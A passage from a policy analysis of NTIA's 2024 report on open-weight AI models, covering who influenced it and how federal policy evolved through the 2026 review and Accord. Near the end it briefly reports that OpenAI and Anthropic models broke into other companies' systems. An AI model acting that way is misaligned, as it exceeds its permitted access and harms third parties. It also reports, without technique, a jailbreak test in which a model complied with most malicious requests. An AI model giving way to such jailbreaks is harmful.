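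Davidson said little in his interview to answer this. He told Axios that the kinds of information NTIA wanted were "not necessarily requirements", and that the report discussed them "at a high level". He hoped companies and researchers would share more of it voluntarily, and thought they could also do a fair amount of the evaluation. He said the government might eventually need to require disclosure. Asked whether the executive order's reporting rules would survive a Trump administration, he said he hoped the approach would last because it had bipartisan support.

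NTIA defended waiting by arguing that an early ban would cut off the evidence the government needed. That is a reasonable argument against a ban, but it doesn't explain why the thresholds, money and agency were missing, because the government could have settled all of those without restricting any models.

NTIA could only advise, and it lacked the expertise to decide how dangerous a biological model must be before the government steps in. That partly excuses it, but it could still have advised the President to put one agency in charge and to review the evidence by a certain date. Neither recommendation would have required legal power or knowledge of weapons.

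*NTIA's Balanced Approach* (Venzke, 2024) defended the recommendation that September. Venzke was a lawyer at the ACLU, which had filed a joint comment. He argued that NTIA's approach was "more than 'wait and see'" because it called for investment in staff and in the capacity to assess harms. His defence works only if somebody makes that investment, which he said the country needed "soon". He also wanted the government to enforce civil rights law against harmful uses of AI, and to require testing and audits.

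The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns of catastrophic risks from advanced AI, raised a deeper objection that money and a lead agency would not have resolved. In its *Response to NTIA AI Open Model Weights RFC* (2024), MIRI accepted that current systems probably did not pose such risks, but said there was no reliable way to determine a model's abilities before training or to rule out unexpected ones afterwards. If that is right, a model could pass every test NTIA wanted and still prove dangerous after its weights were public. Tests of closed models might catch some of these abilities earlier, but they could not reliably rule out others either.

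## Influence outside the public comments

NTIA based its findings on the comments and on what it called "extensive stakeholder outreach", including two public events. The outreach began ten weeks before NTIA published its questions. Yackee's study of transport rules suggests that officials are especially open to persuasion at that stage. By the time the comments arrived, people had already made several of the same arguments to NTIA's staff in person.

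### The December launch

NTIA's summary doesn't name the two public events. They were probably the launch at CDT on 13 December 2023 and a discussion of national security at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, on 21 March 2024.

A rough transcript of the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Launch of NTIA's Public Consultation Process on Widely Available AI Foundation Model* (2023) records a panel moderated by Kevin Li, who worked on policy at NTIA. The panellists were Kevin Bankston of CDT, Peter Cihon of GitHub, Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University and Elizabeth Seger of the Centre for the Governance of AI. Bankston, Cihon and Kapoor later co-wrote the 2024 paper on marginal risk, while Seger had led the main published case for caution.

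Much of what they said has a counterpart in NTIA's report:

| Argument at the launch | Who made it | Related part of the report |
|---|---|---|
| Compare open models with closed ones and with information people can already find | Cihon and Kapoor | The definition of marginal risk |
| Small models can do many of the same harms, and attempts to stop them spreading will fail | Bankston | The comparison with models below the size threshold |
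| The First Amendment probably requires narrow rules | Bankston | The case against restrictions |
| Watch for new capabilities at the frontier | Seger | The advice to monitor |
| Guard the later steps towards a weapon, such as DNA synthesis | Kapoor and Seger | The advice to consider controls on physical materials |

Li himself spoke of "marginal risks" and asked the panel what the right baseline was. NTIA's staff were therefore using the term about three months before Davidson's remark at CSIS, so the written comments are even less likely to have introduced it.

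The transcript also weakens the case that written comments introduced the free speech argument. Chilson and Whitehair were right that the request for comment had not raised the First Amendment, but Bankston had raised it in front of NTIA officials in December. The earlier estimate assumed a 60 percent chance that NTIA would have covered the subject without comments. If Bankston's remark raised that to 80 percent, the match is only 1.25 times as likely with a persuasive comment as without one. Someone who initially saw a 50 percent chance that a comment persuaded NTIA should then move to about 56 percent instead of 63. The comments deserve somewhat less credit as a result, but CDT does not, because it may have persuaded NTIA before it filed anything. The same applies to the point about small models.

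(The captions sometimes name the wrong speaker. They give Cihon a remark about the government once treating encryption code like a munition, but the speaker describes CDT's priorities and Seger answers him as "Kevin".)

Three of the four panellists mainly defended openness, but the panel was less divided than this suggests. Seger, the most cautious of the four, worried more about future models than current ones, as she had in her paper, and said that "prudence demands watching what happens on the frontier". Her view was the closest on the panel to the advice NTIA eventually gave, although she also wanted developers to be careful about releasing weights as capabilities grew.

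### Meetings during the comment period

NTIA also held a series of listening sessions. The Open Source Initiative's *NTIA engages civil society on questions of open foundation models for AI* describes one, which CDT organised for civil society groups, as a "generous two hour session with NTIA staff". According to this account, participants asked for more research into which risks were unacceptable, and wanted the government to act against bad behaviour instead of regulating the technology. OSI's director, Stefano Maffulli, criticised some supposedly open models, saying that licence terms like those of Meta's Llama 2 were designed to favour a single company.

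OSI was campaigning for openness, so its summary may leave out dissent. According to the summary, NTIA's staff asked what they could learn from open-source software's history with the federal government. The request for comment included a similar question, so the staff were probably pursuing an existing interest.

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo moderated a separate roundtable before the comment deadline. The Department of Commerce's *Readout of Secretary Raimondo's Meeting with Stakeholders on Open AI Models* (2024) lists the organisations that attended:

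- **AI companies:** Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Scale AI.
- **Research and technical bodies:** RAND, MLCommons and Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models.
- **Advocacy groups and think tanks:** CDT, Demos and Upturn.
- **Investors:** Greylock, a venture capital firm.

The readout lists the topics discussed, including marginal risks and benefits, but not what anyone argued. It shows that access was not limited to supporters of openness. It also shows that Anthropic spoke to the Secretary, although NTIA cited no comment from the company.

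CDO Magazine seems to have merged this roundtable with the CSIS event, where Davidson made his remark about what NTIA had "already learned", so the organisations at the roundtable may not have been there when he made it. In *National Security and Open Weight Models*, Davidson (2024) asked at CSIS how foreign adversaries might use open models and how such models could support American security. NTIA therefore seems to have wanted help with the part of the subject furthest from its usual work.

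Some groups wrote to officials directly. The Open Technology Institute said in *OTI Joins Civil Society Organizations and Academics in Urging the Commerce Department* (2024) that it had joined 46 organisations and academics in sending the joint civil society letter to Raimondo. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's comment mentions a separate letter from trade associations asking for more time to comment.

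The Future of Life Institute, MIRI and the Center for AI Policy do not appear among the launch panellists or the roundtable's attendees. NTIA may have met them at other sessions. If it didn't, officials encountered the most pessimistic views mainly in writing, with nobody present to respond to any doubts the officials had.

### Input from other agencies

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect government and private networks, sent NTIA a response in May 2024, more than a month after the public deadline. *With Open Source Artificial Intelligence, Don't Forget the Lessons of Open Source*, by two CISA officials, Cable and Black, summarises the argument. It divides harms into those that the person running a model wants, such as a cyberattack, and those that the person is trying to avoid, such as a security flaw in a power company's system. Developers can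 do more about the second kind, because the person running the model has no reason to remove the protections.

NTIA adopted this distinction and apparently some of the wording. Cable and Black wrote that, "promisingly", building protections against unwanted harms is "more readily possible". NTIA wrote, "Promisingly, it is more readily possible to prevent these types of harms", and cited CISA's response for the point. This is one of the clearest signs in the report that a particular submission shaped NTIA's text, though the point is modest and did not decide the verdict.

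CISA's response also claimed, more broadly, that responsibly developed open models were likely to be less susceptible to harm and misuse, on the whole, than models the public could not audit. This is less convincing, because public scrutiny does little to stop someone who removes the safeguards, and Cable and Black conceded that malicious users would inevitably get round many protections. They relied partly on the history of security software, where most experts think free tools have helped defenders more than attackers. Seger had warned at the launch, as in her paper, that this might not hold for AI.

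The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, also favoured openness. On 10 July 2024 its technology staff published a statement on open-weight models. The staff expected the models to encourage innovation and competition and to reduce costs, as quoted by Jung in *TechFreedom Delivers Remarks at FTC's August Open Commission Meeting*. They also described risks from those lower costs and lower barriers. NTIA cited the statement in its chapter on competition, but the statement appeared only 16 days before NTIA's deadline. Unless the two agencies had talked earlier, it probably came too late to change much.

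FTC chair Lina Khan went further in a speech on 25 July. Bloomberg Government's *FTC's Khan Backs Open AI Models in Bid to Avoid Monopolies* (2024) quotes her as saying that open-weight models could free start-ups from the "arbitrary whims" of closed developers and cloud companies. NTIA had to deliver its report the next day, so the speech is better evidence of what officials in that administration already thought than of what influenced NTIA.

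The State Department's role is much harder to trace, because NTIA does not attribute any passage to the required consultation. NTIA's notes cite a State Department page on gendered disinformation, but that page was already public.

### Congress, the White House and lobbying

Members of Congress were pushing in different directions. In June 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta with concerns about the leak of its first Llama model and the potential for misuse. Communications Daily's *Davidson Wants NTIA to Focus on Pragmatic, Law-Based AI Solutions* (2023) reported that, around the time of NTIA's launch, congressional Republicans were warning the Biden administration about its approach. Neither shows that a member of Congress changed the report, but NTIA knew that any strong recommendation would have critics in Congress.

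NTIA sent its report to the White House the week before publication. The White House has to disclose meetings with outsiders about a significant regulation it is reviewing, but not about a report that proposes no regulation. Without NTIA's draft, nobody outside the government can tell what the White House changed, if anything.

Lobbying disclosures could show only part of the influence outside the public comments. Registered lobbyists report every quarter which issues they worked on, which agencies they contacted and how much they earned or spent. They don't have to name the officials they spoke to or say what they asked for, so a company's report might show that it lobbied the Commerce Department about open-source AI but not which policy it wanted. The law covers contacts with senior and politically appointed officials, so a call to Davidson could count but a call to most career staff would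 not. It also exempts comments filed in a public proceeding.

The published record shows that certain meetings took place and, for a few, who attended. It cannot show what persuaded officials in private, or how the State Department and the White House affected the final text. Officials' calendars and emails would be more useful. Anyone can request them under the Freedom of Information Act, though agencies can withhold drafts and internal advice.

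### Davidson's former employers

Davidson had worked for several organisations that filed comments. According to his official Department of Commerce biography, *Alan Davidson*, he was associate director of CDT in the early days of internet policy. He later started Google's public policy office in Washington and led its policy work in the Americas for seven years, until 2012. He also directed OTI, served as the Commerce Department's first director of digital economy under President Obama, and was a vice-president at Mozilla immediately before joining NTIA.

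NTIA cited 51 filers, including all four of these former employers. The four received 26 of the 143 citations, or 18 percent. They averaged 6.5 citations each, compared with about 2.5 for the other 47 filers.

The gap is noticeable, but it isn't evidence of favouritism. These are large, experienced policy organisations that NTIA would probably have cited often under any administrator. NTIA cited RAND and Hugging Face, which do not appear in Davidson's biography, more often than Mozilla, Google or OTI. His career was also public knowledge, and people who run technology agencies have often worked in the small field of technology policy.

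After leaving government, Davidson became head of government affairs at Databricks, according to the company's *Alan Davidson*. Databricks had opposed restrictions, but it got less than it asked for because NTIA kept the option of restricting future models. A later job is poor evidence about earlier decisions, since a company may want to hire a former NTIA head for his experience regardless of what he decided.

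### Who funds the groups

Groups on both sides of the debate depend partly on money from people or companies with an interest in AI policy.

CDT's published lists of donors have included Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Most of Mozilla's revenue has long come from Google, which pays to be the default search engine in Firefox. New America, OTI's parent organisation, has received substantial support from Google and its former chief executive, Eric Schmidt. In 2017 New America parted with a team of researchers after the team's leader praised a European fine against Google. Critics blamed Google's influence. New America's president, Anne-Marie Slaughter, denied this and said the team's leader had failed to work openly with colleagues.

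On the other side, Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), a grant-maker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, has been a major source of money for work on catastrophic risks from AI. It gave $55 million to establish CSET in 2019 and has also funded RAND and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. It supports the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places fellows with technical expertise in congressional offices and federal agencies.

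Politico reported in 2023 that critics thought this network drew policymakers' attention to speculative dangers and could help the leading AI companies by encouraging rules that smaller rivals would struggle to meet. Horizon says it is non-partisan and does not direct its fellows' work. Politico also reported that RAND had helped draft parts of Biden's executive order, though this does not show that RAND wrote the section on open weights. If the report is correct, RAND had influence before NTIA received its assignment. RAND defended its research as independent.

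The comments do not closely match the interests of either set of donors. Google kept its most advanced models closed, so it had little commercial reason to pay Mozilla to argue for open ones. Mozilla also warned NTIA that big companies could exploit openness. In the passages NTIA quoted, RAND, CSET and the Johns Hopkins center did not ask for an immediate ban.

The citations are also split fairly evenly, with 22 for CDT, Mozilla and OTI combined and 19 for RAND, CSET and the Johns Hopkins center. Funding probably helped all six by paying for staff who could write a detailed comment in 30 days. That is an advantage over volunteers and small organisations, even if no donor told a group what to write.

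### Access, outlook and quality

CDT is the strongest evidence that access matters. It took part in the launch panel, a listening session and Raimondo's roundtable, and two of the arguments Bankston made in December ended up in the report. Meta and OpenAI also attended the roundtable but achieved less, with NTIA citing each of them in only two notes. Access may matter most before an agency has written its questions, and of the three, only CDT took part in the launch panel.

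A shared outlook is the simplest explanation for the report's general direction. Davidson had already warned in December that closed systems could hold back experimentation, and he had spent much of his career at organisations that shared this view. CISA and the FTC's staff also saw considerable value in open models, and NTIA described its advice as following "longstanding U.S. government policies" in favour of wide access to digital technology, so a different head of NTIA might well have reached a similar verdict. Officials who already agreed with CDT and Mozilla would also have found those groups' comments easier to use, without private persuasion.

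The quality of the comments explains much of the rest, especially how often NTIA cited them. CDT's long comment gave NTIA a lot to cite. The Open Technology Institute ended its comment with specific recommendations, including common requirements for responsible development at every level of openness. But length wasn't essential. NTIA cited RAND nine times, though the passages it quotes come mostly from three pages.

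These explanations are hard to separate because each factor can produce the others. A group that meets officials learns what they need and can write a more useful comment, while a group known for useful comments gets invited to more meetings. Removing the names from the comments and asking independent experts to score them would test part of this. If comments from Davidson's former employers were cited more than others with similar scores, access or a shared outlook would be the likelier explanation. If they weren't, quality would be enough to explain the citations, though not necessarily the verdict.

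## Whether the report shaped later federal policy

Biden left office less than six months after NTIA published its advice. Neither he nor President Trump restricted the release of open weights, so on the main question the government has done what NTIA recommended. This is weak evidence of the report's influence, because both administrations had their own reasons to leave developers alone. A later decision would be stronger evidence if officials cited the report or used its distinctive reasoning. An export rule from January 2025 comes closest to meeting that standard, though no company ever had to comply with it.

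### The export rule of January 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, is part of the Commerce Department, as is NTIA. A week before Trump took office, BIS issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which tightened controls on AI chips and put export controls on model weights for the first time. BIS said that countries and companies that accepted its security conditions would get access to AI models and large groups of chips.

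The rule covered only closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which BIS (2025) described in the Federal Register as "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". The law firm Akin confirmed in *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* that the rule did not control weights that were freely available to the public.

Approved data-centre operators had to keep controlled weights on dedicated devices and limit how fast data could leave through each interface, so that nobody could quietly copy the model. But BIS added that none of these conditions applied to the "intentional publication of model weights, data, or code". A developer therefore had to guard its weights against theft but was free to publish them. This contrast makes more sense if the aim is to protect secrets that a developer has chosen to keep than if the aim is to keep dangerous capabilities away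 from rival states.

BIS's reasons resemble NTIA's. It judged that the benefits of letting developers publish weights without a licence "currently outweigh the risks". The quotation comes from *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay that the forum LessWrong rejected as machine-written, so the wording may not be exact. BIS also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, reasoning that an adversary would not bother to steal a model weaker than one it could download. This applies the idea of marginal risk, with already released weights as the baseline. It has the weakness described earlier, since each stronger open release would have freed more closed models from control.

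NTIA may well have influenced this reasoning, since the two agencies share a department and the rule came out less than six months after the report. But where BIS first describes the risks, it cites the intelligence community's annual threat assessment and a Department of Homeland Security report on AI and weapons, not NTIA. Export law already excluded most published technology, so BIS's lawyers would probably have started from an exemption anyway. The comparison of benefits with risks is therefore a better sign of NTIA's influence than the exemption itself.

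On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, BIS told its enforcement officials not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement. BIS complained that the rule burdened American companies and offended countries placed in a lower tier. Neither complaint had much to do with open weights, and rescinding the rule did not change their legal status.

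### From Biden's order to the AI Action Plan

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. The revocation left NTIA's completed report in place but removed the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model and its reporting duties for developers, both of which NTIA had expected the government to build on. Three days later, Trump ordered his advisers to write a new plan for AI.

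The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) asked the public for ideas that February. Its request listed "open source development" as one of about twenty topics, whereas NTIA had asked 39 detailed sub-questions about open weights. OSTP received over 10,000 comments, roughly thirty times as many as NTIA. OpenAI's comment described DeepSeek's models as both state-controlled and freely available.

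OSTP published the comments but did not explain which ones changed the plan, and a reliable breakdown of the filers by type is hard to find. The number of comments therefore doesn't show how much the public influenced the result. A comment on open weights was probably more likely to be read carefully at NTIA, which received 332 comments on that one subject, than at OSTP, which received 10,000 on subjects ranging from energy to copyright.

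The US federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), published that July, supports open-source and open-weight models more warmly than NTIA had. Three of its reasons are familiar from NTIA's report:

- Start-ups can use open models without depending on a closed provider.
- Businesses and governments can use them without sending sensitive data to an outside company.
- Academic researchers need access to weights, and often to training data, for rigorous experiments.

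The White House added that open models could become global standards and that America needed leading ones "founded on American values". It left the choice between open and closed release to developers and told agencies to create a supportive environment, for example by making it easier for researchers to get computing power. It also told NTIA, which had earlier advised the government to monitor open models, to bring people together to encourage small and medium-sized businesses to adopt them.

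The plan does not cite NTIA's report, and it has no test of marginal risk and no thresholds at which support for open weights would end. The White House did want the government to evaluate leading AI systems for national security risks, and it wanted federally funded laboratories to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders. NTIA had suggested controls on physical materials as an alternative to controls on weights. But DNA screening was already in Biden's 2023 order, so the overlap is not good evidence that NTIA's report influenced the plan.

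### The 2024 arguments and competition with China

DeepSeek released R1 on the day of Trump's inauguration, and within a week Trump described it as a wake-up call for American industry. The AI Action Plan's full title begins "Winning the Race". These facts suggest but don't establish that rivalry with China had replaced the arguments of 2024.

American politicians from both parties already favoured openness before DeepSeek released R1, so the timing suggests that Chinese competition only made the argument more urgent and prominent. NTIA had argued six months before the release that open American models would spread American influence. J. D. Vance, later Trump's vice-president, had publicly supported open-source AI as a senator in 2024. In December 2024, a bipartisan House task force found limited evidence for restricting open models, a conclusion very close to NTIA's.

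Competition from China also became a bigger practical problem. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford brief by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, describes DeepSeek as one of several important Chinese developers of open-weight models. By September 2025, 63 percent of new fine-tuned models on Hugging Face were based on Chinese models. This undercut NTIA's argument about American influence.

People outside government also kept making the arguments from 2024. According to a summary by eTrade for all, a 2026 open letter, apparently the one Microsoft published that August, relies on lower costs, faster collaboration, competition, security and user control. All of these arguments were familiar by the time NTIA's comment period closed. ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions* calls the December 2023 Stanford brief by Bommasani and colleagues "the backbone of the policy conversation". If that is right,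 the academic work that influenced NTIA kept influencing the debate directly, and later supporters of openness did not need to get its arguments from NTIA's report.

Federal testing of Chinese models shows how the purpose of monitoring changed. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). That September, CAISI published an evaluation comparing three DeepSeek models with American ones on performance, cost, security and political bias. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, while the American models complied with 8 percent. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as proof that relying on foreign AI was dangerous.

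CAISI's evaluation did more to monitor open-weight models than the government had managed in 2024. But it mainly compared Chinese models with American ones, not open models with closed ones. The 94 percent figure also measures how a model behaves with its safeguards in place. That matters to a company choosing a model for its customers, but much less to a criminal, who could strip the safeguards from an American open model too. The evaluation was therefore more useful for deciding which models to buy than which weights are too dangerous to release.

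### What became of the monitoring advice

NTIA had recommended monitoring without naming an agency to do it or setting a budget. Some of the work went ahead, but mostly for reasons that did not depend on the report:

| NTIA's advice | What happened |
|---|---|
| Test closed models for early warning of what open ones will do | The AI Safety Institute signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. In 2026 the White House added a voluntary review before release. |
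| Require audits and disclosure where appropriate | BIS proposed compulsory reporting in September 2024 but had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the order behind it. |
| Set criteria for testing open-weight models before release | The 2026 review exempts open models from American companies. |
| Keep a portfolio of risks with indicators and thresholds | No agency appears to have published one. |
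| Track how far open models trail closed ones | CAISI has compared Chinese open models with leading American ones, though not as part of a regular public series that NTIA's plan would need. |
| Support open models and research | The Action Plan adopted this and went further. |

The testing agreements came a month after the report, but the institute was already planning to test leading models before NTIA finished writing, and NTIA mentioned those plans. The proposed reporting rule also came from Biden's order, not from NTIA's advice. NTIA contributed a way to connect testing and reporting to decisions about open weights, but that connection disappeared.

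The report's influence is also hard to trace in the AI Safety Institute's guidance on managing the misuse of foundation models. The institute published a second draft in January 2025 that gave more attention to marginal risk and to the needs of open developers, and it said it had made these changes in response to public feedback. Unlike NTIA, the institute had published an earlier draft, so readers can check what changed. Comparing the drafts suggests that the institute's own commenters deserve some of the credit. But NTIA's report came out between the two drafts, so it may have prompted some of those comments or encouraged the institute to accept them.

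The most serious gap is in testing open models before release, which NTIA had wanted to start immediately. The government has since built a testing programme for closed models but left out American open models, which, unlike closed models, cannot be withdrawn once released.

### Companies that changed course

In its 2024 comment to NTIA, OpenAI said that keeping weights closed helped it stop state-linked hackers. In January 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source, and in August it released the weights of its gpt-oss models. This was only a partial reversal, because the 2024 comment had not asked for a ban and OpenAI still kept its most capable models closed.

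Meta, the best-known corporate supporter of openness in 2024, moved the other way. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would need to be careful about what it chose to open source, and in April 2026 the company released its new model, Muse Spark, without the weights. This fits the warning from the ACLU and its partners that large developers might later withdraw open access, though it doesn't show that Meta had planned this from the start.

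These changes affect how much weight a company's comment deserves. Meta's comment accurately described a policy that suited the company in March 2024, but Meta had not committed to keep releasing its best models. NTIA's advice, like the later Action Plan, left developers to choose whether to release their weights. Companies make that choice for commercial reasons, so there could be fewer good American open-weight models even if the government doesn't restrict them.

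### The 2026 review

In June 2026 Trump signed an order creating a voluntary government review of certain frontier models before release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* describes the order as completing "a full circle" in 17 months. However, the voluntary review does not fully restore Biden's policy, which had required developers to report to the government.

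Officials explained the details of the government review to AI companies at the White House on 4 August. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reported that the review would cover closed American models with state-of-the-art abilities in cybersecurity and hacking, and would exempt open models from American companies, including Nvidia. The people he spoke to expected the review to affect mainly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They also thought companies and officials might disagree about what counted as state of the art.

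Calling the review "voluntary" may understate the pressure on developers to take part. According to Ramkumar, industry executives thought skipping it would be risky, particularly if a safety problem came to light later, and OpenAI had delayed its latest tools while officials finished the framework. An exemption from such a review is therefore valuable to a developer.

Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) also reported the exemption in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. Xinhua, China's state news agency, added in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) that initially exempt open-weight models might have to undergo review later if they became much more capable. This resembles NTIA's advice to leave open models alone until the evidence changed. Such a review would come too late for weights that are already public.

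NTIA would probably have approved of testing the leading closed models, since it expected open ones to catch up with them. But it spared open models because it thought current ones added too little measurable risk to justify restrictions, whereas Ramkumar presents the 2026 exemption as part of an attempt to make AI safe without slowing innovation. Both reasons lead to the same treatment today. If somebody showed that an open model added a lot of risk, however, NTIA's argument would favour restricting similar models, while an argument from innovation might not.

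Hess (2026) reported in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether officials used marginal risk, relied on NTIA or considered open models at any length. NTIA's report gave them far more to examine, although it has misplaced endnotes.

Not every White House document supported openness, either. Later that August, Stan (2026) pointed out in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* that open-weight AI was missing from a list of 15 technologies critical to national security. The omission may mean very little, since open release is more a way of distributing a technology than a technology in itself. But the administration had said a year earlier that open models had strategic value, and it could easily have repeated that in the list.

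### The Accord

On 29 September 2026, the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page document that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called the accord "morally binding". It mentions possible future laws or regulations without specifying what they might contain.

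Basu reports no public consultation and no provision specifically about open weights. The government did not have to consult anyone because the Accord is a set of promises, not a rule. Its controls apply to companies, so they could in principle cover a decision by Meta or Nvidia to release weights. But an auditor can only help with that decision before the release, and Basu mentions no requirement for an audit at that point. Developers that did not sign, including the Chinese companies behind many of the best open models, made no promises.

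The signatories disagreed about what they had achieved. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the Accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks credited the companies with "accepting responsibility" for safety.

The procedures behind these decisions differ a great deal:

| Decision | Public input | Published reasons | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTIA report, July 2024 | 332 comments beforehand | About fifty pages with endnotes | Advice |
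| Export rule, January 2025 | Comments invited after BIS issued it | A 41-page rule with a preamble | Binding, but rescinded before companies had to comply |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Over 10,000 comments beforehand | A short case for open models | Instructions to agencies |
| Review framework, August 2026 | Meeting with AI companies | None published | Voluntary |
| Accord, September 2026 | None reported | One page | Voluntary |

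The export rule shows why the number of comments should not be treated as a measure of legitimacy. It was the only one of the five that would have bound companies by law, yet the official record showed only 67 comments in mid-May 2025, just after the deadline. BIS may not have posted all of them by then. Two days before the deadline, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule, so anyone who filed after that was commenting on a policy the government had abandoned.

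By 2026 the main participants were companies and White House officials. This fits the wider decline in public participation that Hart-Curran and Kranz describe, although speed and secrecy have some justification when the subject is hacking. Several of these companies had also filed comments in 2024. Groups absent from White House meetings lost the most influence, such as CDT, the ACLU and the biosecurity institutes, which had received many of the citations in NTIA's report.

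### Proposals after the rise in hacking

OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged in the summer of 2026 that their models had broken into other companies' systems, and AI-assisted attacks by people rose that autumn. Such evidence might have led the federal government to reconsider open weights, but it appears not to have restricted their release by early December, perhaps partly because the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic involved closed models.

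Lawyers outside government did make proposals. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control once they publish weights, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Two possible chokepoints are the decision to publish and access to the computing power needed to train or run large models. However, controls on computing power would have little effect on small models, which NTIA had already found could do serious harm.

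A month later, *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) took up the constitutional question that Bankston had raised at NTIA's launch and several filers had pressed in their comments. Vagle thinks it is still unclear whether weights are speech. He wants any licensing system to include First Amendment protections from the start, rather than waiting for courts to decide. NTIA had also left the question open, and more than two years later a government that wanted to license open weights would still need to do the legal analysis.
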